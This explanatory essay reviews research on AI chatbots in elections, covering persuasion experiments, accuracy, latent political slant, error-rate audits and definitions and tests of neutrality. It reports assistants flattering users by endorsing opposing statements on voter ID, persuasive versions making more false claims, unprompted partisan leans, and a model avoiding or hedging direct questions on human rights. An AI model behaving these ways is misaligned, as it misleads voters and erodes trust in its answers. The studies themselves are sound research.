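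Their own experiments covered only two issues, compared with 707 in the *Science* study, and Americans have already heard most of the arguments on both. Together, the results probably mean that information usually helps, but that telling a model to use it doesn't reliably make the model more persuasive. Anyone estimating the risk from a new model would have to test that model.

Deliberative democrats may find it encouraging that people apparently respond to evidence even when it contradicts their party, and Vargiu and Nai conclude that civility and facts still matter. But the median conversation in the debater experiment lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims works out to roughly one every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check them. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data cannot show why the number of claims matters. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely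 to include the one argument a person finds convincing. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without examining it, which would be much closer to manipulation than to reasoning but would produce the same shift in attitudes.

### The price in accuracy

In the *Science* study, an AI fact-checker, whose ratings correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers, judged 81% of the models' claims accurate. The more persuasive versions were less accurate. Instructing the newer GPT-4o to supply information lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The reward model also made the openly available models slightly less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that in the most persuasive combinations, the chatbot made 22.5 claims per conversation and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% on average. That is roughly seven inaccurate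 claims per conversation instead of one.

False claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims. An explanation quoted by Science News is that anyone who needs a million facts will eventually "run out of good ones". The trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness also isn't inevitable, because models that had learned to imitate successful conversations became more accurate without losing any persuasiveness. A company could in principle train for accuracy and keep most of the effect, though a campaign that cared only about votes would have no obvious reason to do so.

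Voters are unlikely to enforce accuracy themselves. In the debater experiment, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

Lin and colleagues told all their models to stick to facts, and most of the claims were accurate. But in all three countries, the models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models' knowledge is uneven. The difference could also reflect the arguments that these candidates' supporters make in the models' training text. And because AI rated the claims, bias in its ratings could explain part of the gap, although the researchers ran a separate check on them. Whatever the cause, the same instructions did not make the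 models equally accurate for both sides. An assistant asked to make the best case for each of two tax plans could likewise make more errors in one case than in the other.

### From opinions to actions

People can change their answer on an opinion scale without effort, but campaigns want them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether AI models could persuade UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and agreed to receive emails from the organisation. Conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with conversations about a non-political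 subject.

Telling the chatbot to supply information had been among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. The researchers also report that the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. They conclude that studies of attitudes may badly misjudge AI's effect on behaviour. That may be right, but the evidence is thin. The comparison rests on 15 versions of the chatbot in one experiment and eight in the other, and those eight did about equally well at getting signatures, which left little variation to correlate with changes in opinion.

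In an exploratory analysis, opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. The turnout result in Lin and colleagues' US experiment looks similar: models arguing for a candidate made that candidate's supporters more likely to say they would vote. An election campaign might therefore gain more from using a chatbot to prompt its own supporters to act than to persuade others, and an experiment that measures only opinion change would miss this effect.

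In another experiment, the team that tested the debaters gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser, even though the canvassers came from a firm that had spent years raising money for that charity. These are still small acts, since signing a petition takes a minute and the £1 came from the researchers. Nobody in these studies had to do anything harder, such as queue to vote or fall out with a friend.

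### How much of this would survive outside a survey?

Most of the effect fades within a month. In Lin and colleagues' US experiment, about a third of the shift remained after that time. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after the same period. The debater study had the longest follow-up, in September 2026, five to ten months after participants' conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A chatbot conversation in January would therefore do little for a candidate in November, though one in the last week of a campaign could matter. None of these studies tested what happens when someone talks to the same chatbot every day.

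A common doubt about such experiments is that participants may simply give the answer they think the researchers want. The follow-ups ease this doubt, because people would probably not keep doing that for ten months.

A harder problem is getting voters' attention. The researchers paid their participants, who had signed up to take part in studies. In the *Science* experiments, people could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, yet they stayed for seven on average, which suggests that many found the conversation interesting. Even so, someone who has agreed to discuss immigration policy for money is very different from a voter who opens ChatGPT to plan dinner. The AI was most persuasive in long exchanges full of information, which are also the hardest to reproduce with people who would rather be doing something else. The persuasiveness of a conversation is a separate question from how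 many voters a campaign could reach this way, and at what cost.

Participants' beliefs about their partner also matter. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on Lin and colleagues' paper, says participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. According to the paper's supplement, however, the researchers in the US experiment told participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and explained only afterwards that they had instructed it to persuade. If the supplement is right, the US result shows what a partisan model can do when people believe it is impartial. That is closer to a voter's situation when using an ordinary assistant, and more worrying than persuasion by an open advocate, although these experiments do not show how much difference a warning would have made.

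Finally, participants in these experiments heard only one side. Lin and colleagues built advocates for both candidates but gave each participant only one. In a real campaign, a voter who has heard 37 claims for the childcare plan may see an advertisement against it or talk to a sister who opposes it. If both parties had equally good chatbots and reached the same voters, much of the effect might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even equal access would leave considerable power with the companies that supply the models, which can decide what positions the models will argue for.

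## Do chatbots influence people who only ask for information?

A chatbot might influence voters even when nobody has told it to argue for anything. An answer about how a childcare plan works has to put some facts first and leave others out, and those choices could unintentionally favour one side. Most of the political messages in Zu's records were requests for information or explanation, so this kind of influence could reach far more people than instructed persuasion. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) found that people who wrote with an opinionated model's help shifted their own views, and called this latent persuasion. Later experiments have mostly found small effects, though their size depends a good deal on what the researchers compared the chatbot with.

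### Learning from a chatbot or a search engine

The most reassuring evidence comes from the UK trials by Luettgau and colleagues, which involved 2,858 people in total. In the first trial, people learned about as much from a chatbot as from a search engine. This held for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Mistral separately. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for search engine users. The true statements in the test came from policy reports by think tanks of differing political leanings.

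The trial did not quite show that chatbots and search are equally effective. On the researchers' statistical scale, looking a topic up widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26. Chatbots and search differed by 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference within 0.05 of zero as negligible, but this range extends past that limit on both sides. Search could be better by as much as a third of the average gain, or chatbots by as much as half of it.

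In a separate trial with 1,711 people, the sycophantic and persuasive versions of GPT-4o did no more damage to people's knowledge than the ordinary version. This result need not conflict with the large effects found when chatbots are instructed to persuade, because the trial mainly measured belief in factual statements, not support for a policy. The persuasive version also argued for a randomly chosen side, so shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the average.

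After researching a topic, people also agreed more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones. Opinions moved by almost the same amount among people who used a search engine as among those who used the chatbot, which suggests that a left-leaning chatbot was not the main cause. The cause could be the choice of topics, the wording of the statements or the material available online.

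The trials covered four issues in one country. The tested models did not search the web, but most chatbots now do, and search engines have added AI summaries. Luettgau and colleagues also left out models with a reputation for strong political bias, and say such models might change beliefs more.

### When accurate answers move opinions

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested slant more directly by using only factually accurate text. They had 1,912 Americans read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and of a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some participants read Wikipedia's version, while others read summaries that GPT-4o had written in response to a neutral request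 or with instructions to frame the events in a liberal or a conservative way. Everyone then answered questions about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

Readers of the Wikipedia text averaged 3.47, and readers of GPT-4o's neutral-request version averaged 3.57. Readers of the deliberately liberal version averaged 3.67, and readers of the deliberately conservative one averaged 3.36. The 0.1 gap between Wikipedia and the neutral-request version equals 2.5 points on a 0–100 scale.

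That gap was statistically significant across the whole sample, but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, although a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect within any of them. No group answered the questions without reading a summary, so the experiment shows that the two texts had different effects, but not which of them influenced people, and Wikipedia may itself be biased.

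The researchers deliberately chose little-known events. Daniel Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that summaries of the attacks of 11 September 2001 would probably have had no effect, because people already hold firm views about them. For an ordinary voter, a policy question may be more like the obscure strike than the attacks. Few people have firm views on how a childcare subsidy should taper off, and those who do are less likely to ask a chatbot about it.

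*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported an apparently larger effect, this time on votes. While Joe Biden was still running for re-election, 695 registered US voters discussed Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 for five exchanges. The researchers did not tell the models to favour either candidate, but all three leaned towards Biden. His lead among participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

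Much of that growth comes from how the researchers counted votes. Participants divided 100% between the two candidates, and anyone who gave Biden more than 50% counted as a Biden voter, so someone who went from 50% to 51% changed from undecided to a Biden voter. By this count, 24% of the undecided participants moved to Biden's side, but the average share given to Biden rose only from 50.8% to 52.4%. Talking to a model raised Biden's share by 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model, compared with 240 people who wrote down their thoughts about the candidates instead.

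Even the smaller figure deserves attention. In Lin and colleagues' US experiment, people who had talked to models campaigning for opposite candidates ended up only 2.9 points apart. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different scales, dates and control conditions, and Potter and colleagues had their models discuss politics rather than answer practical questions. But views of well-known candidates are hard to change, and a model's unintended lean may shift them nearly as much as deliberate campaigning does.

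The more slanted models did not always influence people more. Llama 3, the most pro-Biden of the three models, moved undecided people furthest, raising their average support for Biden from 50% to 57%. But it barely moved Trump supporters, some of whom complained about left-wing bias in the models' answers. GPT-4, the least slanted, raised Trump supporters' average support for Biden from 8.2% to 11.5%. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment in which some people read a warning about ChatGPT's political bias before talking to it, concludes that a chatbot persuades less when people think it is biased. A slight lean that readers do not notice may therefore persuade a party's opponents more than an obvious one. Most readers may well miss such a lean, since 62% of the UK voters who had used chatbots for politics in 2024 told Luettgau and colleagues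 that the chatbots seemed neutral.

### What Forum AI counted as a failure

Wrong answers can also mislead voters. In May 2026, Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reported that a chatbot's answer to a question about the US midterms had a 90% chance of being materially flawed. The startup, which evaluates chatbots, had asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok 3,136 questions about politics and other news topics and collected 12,542 answers.

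An election answer failed if it contained a factual error, leaned clearly towards one party or cited a news outlet controlled by a foreign state. Even an accurate and balanced answer failed if it cited China's *Global Times*. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. About 54% failed only because of their lean or their sources, so Anchor Change's headline that the tools are "wrong 90% of the time" is misleading. Katie Harbath, who wrote the Anchor Change article, discloses that she is one of Forum AI's experts.

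The 90% figure is also hard to reconcile with Forum AI's results across all topics, where almost a quarter of answers failed on neutrality and about 15% cited state-controlled media. Either the election answers did far worse than the rest, or the source test was broader than the company's summary suggests. The Star calls the third criterion "source selection", which could cover more than state media.

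Across all topics, Forum AI found at least one error in about 9% of ChatGPT's answers, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. Gemini, for instance, put the 2026 rise in some Arkansas health insurance premiums at 65% to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%. Election campaigns produce a lot of breaking news, on which Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports an error rate of 44%, compared with 26% on questions whose answers change slowly.

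Forum AI used its own AI models as judges, adjusting them until they agreed with a bipartisan group of experts 86% of the time. Anthropic responded by asking to see the underlying data. The choice of questions also affects the results, because a model could do well on questions about voting procedures and badly on the news, or the reverse. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested six models, and three-quarters of its prompts for each state were ordinary questions about when, where and how to vote.

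### Compared with what?

Whether an error rate of 36% leaves voters worse off depends on what they would otherwise have read. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin, who also worked on the *Science* study of persuasion, makes this point about chatbot research in general. He gives the example of a drug that may look helpful when tested against a placebo but useless when tested against the treatment patients already receive. To learn how chatbots affect society, researchers have to compare using them with what people would have done without them.

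How much chatbots appear to improve public knowledge depends on what they are compared with. Tappin describes US experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety in which ChatGPT users ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who had looked nothing up, but not more accurate than people who had searched the web. Experiments that compared chatbots with material written by experts, such as World Health Organization reports, had mixed results, and in some the chatbot did worse. Most of this research used models that companies have since replaced.

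Asking an assistant may leave a voter worse off if they would otherwise have read both parties' tax plans. It may help a voter who would have relied on a social media clip or asked nobody, even if the answer contains a mistake. Researchers don't yet know which case is more common. Records show that people click through to source websites less often when they see an AI summary, but these records don't cover the conversations with friends and relatives that a chatbot may also replace.

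Tappin finds the same gap in the European Union's AI Act. The Act bans manipulative techniques that lead people to take a decision "they would not have otherwise taken" and that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. As far as Tappin can tell, neither the Act nor its guidelines specify whether "otherwise" means using no AI, a different version of the same AI or some other source of information. Whether a conversation counts as illegal manipulation could therefore depend on which comparison is used.

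Tappin's argument is hard to fault for a single voter. For a whole electorate, the comparison also has to include how many independent sources people use. Suppose an assistant replaces a hundred newspapers, websites and opinionated relatives, and is as accurate as their average. No voter would necessarily be worse informed, but they would all get the same mistakes and the same political lean.

### The price of attention

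A message's influence on an electorate is the number of people it reaches multiplied by its average effect per person. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that reach usually matters more because it varies much more. Some posts reach a hundred times as many people as a typical post, while even very good messages are rarely ten times as persuasive as an average one.

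In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated what it would cost a campaign to get people to talk to a persuasive chatbot. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat, then tested offering a $1 reward. They also calculated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants.

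| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement with $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Video advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

The chatbot looks cheaper because of the third column. In the first of the team's two experiments, a chatbot and a video each raised support for lower college fees for immigrants without legal status by about 5 percentage points, measured a month later. Chen and colleagues assumed that all of the chatbot's effect would survive outside a survey but only 1% of the video's would, the lowest estimate from 12 experts they asked. With the experts' median estimate of 14%, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot. The researchers acknowledge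 that they treated the two differently. They also measured support for a policy, so "persuaded voter" does not mean a changed vote.

The researchers' figures on reach are more informative than their prices. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement with the reward, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and, on the researchers' generous assumption, 57,000 persuaded people. Prolific had only about 110,000 active US users, so a campaign recruiting there would soon run out of people to pay.

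An AI company does not have to get voters to talk to its assistant, because people already bring it their questions. According to States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), a Pew survey in June 2026 found that about half of US adults use chatbots, up from a third two years earlier, and about one in four use them every day. A slight political lean in an assistant's default answers could therefore reach more voters than a campaign's far more persuasive chatbot, without anyone paying to spread it.

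### How 150,000 votes could change

Imagine an election with 150 million voters. One in five asks an assistant about it, and one in 200 of those changes their vote because of the answer:

150,000,000 × 1/5 × 1/200 = 150,000 votes

Both fractions are guesses. The first has some support from Britain, where, according to Anchor Change, one in five adults told the think tank Demos that they had used a chatbot or AI search service for information about recent elections. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* reports a lower share in the US. If that 8% also applies to voters, the first fraction is too high for the 2026 US midterms, and the total falls to 60,000. The second fraction has even less support. Experiments have measured opinions and stated preferences after one sitting, but nobody has followed people who asked a neutral question to see how they voted.

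How much these changes affect the result depends on their direction. If all 150,000 people switch from the same party to the other, the gap between the parties changes by 300,000 votes, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. If the direction of each switch is as random as a coin toss, one party will typically gain only a few hundred more switchers than the other (the square root of 150,000 is about 390). A slant that appears in every conversation can therefore affect the result far more than random errors, which mostly cancel out but are still unfair to the voters they mislead.

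Opposing slants only partly cancel out, because some assistants have many more users than others. Among the election answers that leaned one way in Forum AI's test, all of Claude's, 92% of ChatGPT's and 90% of Gemini's leaned left, while 76% of Grok's leaned right. ChatGPT and Gemini are also much more widely used than Grok. Suppose left-leaning answers caused 90% of the 150,000 switches and right-leaning answers caused the other 10%. Then 135,000 people would move one way and 15,000 the other, a net shift of 120,000. A more even split would reduce the net shift, but if it happened because each party's supporters had chosen an assistant that agreed with them, they would also hear less from the other side.

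An average can hide slants within a single model, too. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul and Ibrahim, 2025) compared 43 models with US legislators, judges and voters. The models looked moderate overall, but only because strongly partisan positions on different topics offset one another. In an experiment in the same paper, voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved 3.5 percentage points towards its measured position. A model that leaned left on immigration and right on taxes could therefore appear balanced overall and still move voters who care about only one of those issues.

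Spread evenly across the 435 districts of the US House of Representatives, 150,000 vote switches would come to about 345 per district, enough to decide only the closest races. The spread would probably be uneven, though, since people are easier to influence when they know little about the candidates or the issue.

The calculation also counts only one conversation per voter. A single small effect would probably fade within weeks, as most of the larger effects of instructed persuasion did, but many people use the same assistant daily. Karell told Dolan that small effects might add up over many uses, and that researchers had yet to find out whether they do. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, point out that partisan media researchers have generally accepted that the effect of one exposure fades quickly and that the effects of repeated exposures accumulate. If the effects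 of repeated answers also accumulate, the estimate of one in 200 could be too low for regular users.

### Answers that nobody else can read

A politically biased newspaper could also move 150,000 votes, but its opponents could quote an unfair sentence and demand a correction that the same readers might see. In Forum AI's test, Claude attributed two remarks about campaign strategy to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier. NPR had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva. Anthropic can improve Claude, but that doesn't help people who have already read a wrong answer and closed the chat.

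Two users of the same assistant may also receive opposite answers. Forum AI gave the chatbots one statement that voter ID laws protect democracy and another that they threaten it. ChatGPT endorsed both statements, while Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini discussed both statements without taking a side. Two siblings who disagree about voter ID could each ask ChatGPT and come away believing that an impartial source had confirmed their view. Such answers might favour neither party overall, so they would barely affect the calculation above, but they could make the siblings' next argument harder to resolve.

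Users are also unlikely to report problems. In the poll reported by Anchor Change, 59% of voters who used AI for political information said they trusted what it told them. According to The Star, Forum AI found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors. Only the companies can see what millions of voters asked and what the assistants replied. Outside testers can look for patterns, but they have to guess what voters ask, and a company may change its model a week after they publish. A candidate who suspects that an assistant is treating them unfairly has to make the case from such tests.

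## What would it mean for an assistant to be politically neutral?

Showing that an assistant treats a candidate unfairly requires some idea of what fair treatment would be. In July 2025 the White House began requiring "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, but Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that it remains unclear how to define neutrality for AI or measure it at scale.

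Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, rejects two definitions of neutrality, including the idea that a neutral assistant never changes anybody's mind. A company could build such an assistant by measuring voting intentions before and after conversations and adjusting the model until the two matched. But a voter who has misread a tax plan ought to change their mind, and this model would have learned to prevent that, perhaps by leaving out the most important fact.

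Giving only facts isn't enough to make an assistant neutral, because a writer can mislead people with true statements by choosing and framing them carefully. Even though Shu and colleagues' summaries were accurate, their framing affected readers' opinions.

### Is full neutrality possible?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible*, define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it. Some of their reasons are philosophical. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, the political centre is also a viewpoint, and staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger. They also argue that no one could confirm that an assistant was neutral, because the effects of its answers are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hard to know.

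Other reasons are technical. The training text contains political biases, and people's ratings of a model's answers may contain them too. Models also generate text partly at random, so a model that is neutral on average could still give a slanted answer.

Fisher and colleagues also doubt that full neutrality is always desirable. Many people prefer an assistant that shares their opinions, and private companies have a right to free speech. If one political camp relies on worse information than another, treating both equally could mean adding misinformation for the sake of balance.

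They argue, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, that neutrality comes in degrees and that companies should still try to get closer to it. That seems right, since people object when a judge is related to the defendant even though no judge is perfectly impartial. Some of their reasons for doubting neutrality are also less damaging than they first appear. The point about moderates applies to an assistant that takes the middle position on everything, but not to one that gives the best case for each tax plan. The point about tolerance matters little in an ordinary election, because an assistant can be neutral between two parties without being neutral about whether either should be allowed to exist.

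A company that says its assistant is neutral has to specify which sides the assistant is neutral between, and in what respect.

### Eight ways to get closer

Fisher and colleagues describe eight ways to approximate political neutrality, four of which concern a single answer. If a user asks which tax plan is better, an assistant could refuse to answer, or avoid the question by giving related information, such as the current top tax rate. It could also present every reasonable view, which they call reasonable pluralism, or take a side and label its answer as biased.

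Three more approximations concern the assistant as a whole. Under uniform neutrality, the assistant gives everyone the same answer, whatever it knows about them. Under reflective neutrality, it matches each user's own politics. A company could also publish its assistant's known leanings, perhaps in a format like a food nutrition label. The last approximation applies to the whole market, where assistants with different slants would compete and users could compare them or choose among them.

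The researchers judge each approach on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control, and find that none does well on all five. They rate refusal as safe, clear and fair, but not useful. Reasonable pluralism is useful and fair, but its answers can be long and can make a weak position look as credible as a strong one. Uniform neutrality falls short only in how much control it gives the user.

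Reflective neutrality fits oddly in this list, because an assistant that agreed with each of two siblings who hold opposite views on voter ID laws would qualify. Few people would call that assistant neutral, and Fisher and colleagues themselves mark reflective neutrality down on fairness. A more practical problem with competition between slanted assistants is that most of the models Fisher and colleagues know of lean liberal.

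An assistant can also be neutral where it shouldn't be. In a trial of four models, researchers asked about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and thought these questions called for direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead presented several viewpoints 69% of the time and avoided the question 17% of the time. Deciding which questions are open is therefore a separate task from answering them neutrally.

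### Four tests and what they count

The most direct test of neutrality is to ask readers. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked people whether a model's answer favoured Democrats or Republicans. An answer counts as neutral on this test if readers perceive no slant. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Hall teaches, users overwhelmingly thought that some of the most popular models leaned left. Many of the models gave more neutral answers after a small change to their instructions, and more users trusted those answers.

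Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2026) measure how well an answer covers different perspectives with the OvertonScore, which they tested with 1,208 participants. Stray and colleagues describe the score as the share of perspectives within the Overton window (the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable) that an answer includes. Adding a missing perspective from that range always raises the score, even if the answer becomes so long that the voter stops reading.

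Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test for equal treatment that uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair approaches the same topic from opposing political perspectives. The requests might ask for a persuasive essay, a funny story or an assessment of the evidence. A Claude model then checks whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score.

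In November 2025 the even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, reports 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Much of the gain came from treating requests for humorous stories and for persuasion more fairly.

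In October Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a website run by AI, also tested the Haiku and Sonnet models on its own 36 pairs of mirrored prompts, and a judge from outside Anthropic rated them even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. These results are broadly reassuring but can't confirm the 99% score, since even a perfect result on 36 pairs is compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

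Leading models now score so close to 100% that the test can't show much about which is fairest. The test also measures a quality that Anthropic rewards during training. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* explains that the company trains Claude to give opposing viewpoints equal depth, engagement and analytical rigour, so a high score mainly confirms that the training achieved its aim.

Using Claude to grade Claude's answers looks like a conflict of interest, though a modest one in practice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Two models can still agree and both be wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

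OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) defines bias through five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying it
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when several are legitimate
- declining a political question without good reason

OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from charged liberal to charged conservative. One question about the US border asks what role it plays in security and the economy, while another begins with the claim that the country is being invaded.

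In the test, a model grades each answer for bias from 0 (none) to 1. The worst scores for older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral questions produced little bias, while emotionally charged ones produced more, especially those from the left. The test does not cover web search, which many political answers now depend on.

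OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one message in a thousand raised a contested question, up to a tenth of the answers to those questions could be biased and OpenAI's estimate would still be correct.

Refusals score differently on the four tests. Readers may see no slant in a refusal, so it can pass the first test. It scores nothing for coverage, and both companies count refusals against a model, although OpenAI excuses those with a good reason.

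Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests also score flattery differently, such as when ChatGPT endorsed both of Forum AI's opposing statements about voter ID laws. Anthropic's main score could rate such a pair of answers as even-handed because both users receive equally warm support, whereas OpenAI's grader should penalise each answer for amplifying the user's view. Anthropic separately records how often a model acknowledges opposing views. In the 2025 test, Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%.

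### Maximum equal approval

Neither company's test asks people on the two sides what they think of the answers. Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes asking them. Under Stray's standard, called maximum equal approval, an assistant's neutral answer would be the one that opposing sides approve of equally and as much as possible. The idea comes from Wikipedia, whose editors try to describe a dispute so that all the major participants will agree that the text presents their own views accurately, even if they disagree with one another.

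Stray and colleagues express political neutrality as a formula. Suppose two groups take opposite sides on a question x. For any answer y, s₁(x, y) is the first group's approval and s₂(x, y) is the second group's, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

The procedure begins by discarding every answer that another answer beats. One answer beats another if it gets more approval from one group and at least as much from the other. The answers that survive form the Pareto frontier, P(x). On this frontier, nobody can please one group more without pleasing the other less. The neutral answer, y*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the groups:

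y* = arg min |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|, over all y in P(x)

Here "arg min" means the answer for which the quantity that follows is smallest.

Suppose an assistant has four possible answers to the tax question, with these invented approval scores:

| Answer | Tax-cut supporters | Childcare supporters | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: argues for the tax cut | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Yes |
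| B: gives the case for each plan | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 | Yes |
| C: refuses to compare them | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | No |
| D: argues for the childcare plan | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.36 | Yes |

Of the answers on the frontier, A, B and D, B has the smallest gap in approval between the two groups, so it is the neutral answer. A rule based only on equality would select C, the refusal, because both groups approve of it equally. But both groups approve of B more, so C is not on the frontier.

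Stray and colleagues mention other ways to compare the groups, such as using the ratio of the two scores or choosing the answer whose lower score is highest. These also select B. All the methods would select the same answer if the frontier were continuous and included some answers that one group liked more and some that the other did, because the frontier would then cross the line of equal approval at exactly one point. But researchers can test only a few answers, so the methods may select different ones.

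The formula can be strict about equality. It would still select B over a fifth answer that scored 0.90 and 0.67, even though tax-cut supporters would like the new answer far more than B and childcare supporters would like it only slightly less.

A more serious problem arises if the assistant can guess which side a user is on. It could then give A to tax-cut supporters and D to childcare supporters. Approval would be 0.80 and 0.78, higher than B's on both sides and just as balanced. The definition excludes this only because both groups have to judge the same answer. Without that condition, the best assistant under maximum equal approval would be one that tells people what they want to hear, so the standard also needs something like Fisher and colleagues' uniform neutrality.

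### What Americans approved of

In May 2026 Stray and colleagues published PARETO, a dataset from testing this standard with 7,434 Americans. They chose 20 issues that depend largely on values, including abortion, gun control and taxes on the wealthy, and took ten questions on each from Reddit posts, some neutral and some heatedly partisan. Five models answered all 200 questions without instructions about balance. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer arguing for each side and a balanced answer that gave each side a paragraph of equal length. All answers were supposed to be at most 150 words.

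Each participant stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response" from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). A score of 0.68 therefore means the average rating was a little below "agree" (0.75), not that 68% of people approved.

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
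|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other type of answer did so on more than three. On average, each group rated it only 0.06 lower than an answer that argued the group's own side. On every issue, at least one of the eight types of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

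Balance reduced approval more on some issues than on others. On abortion, approval on the conservative side was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one-sided answer, and on moving police funds to social services it was 14% lower on the liberal side. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people objecting to any inclusion of the other side. One participant wrote of a balanced answer about school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

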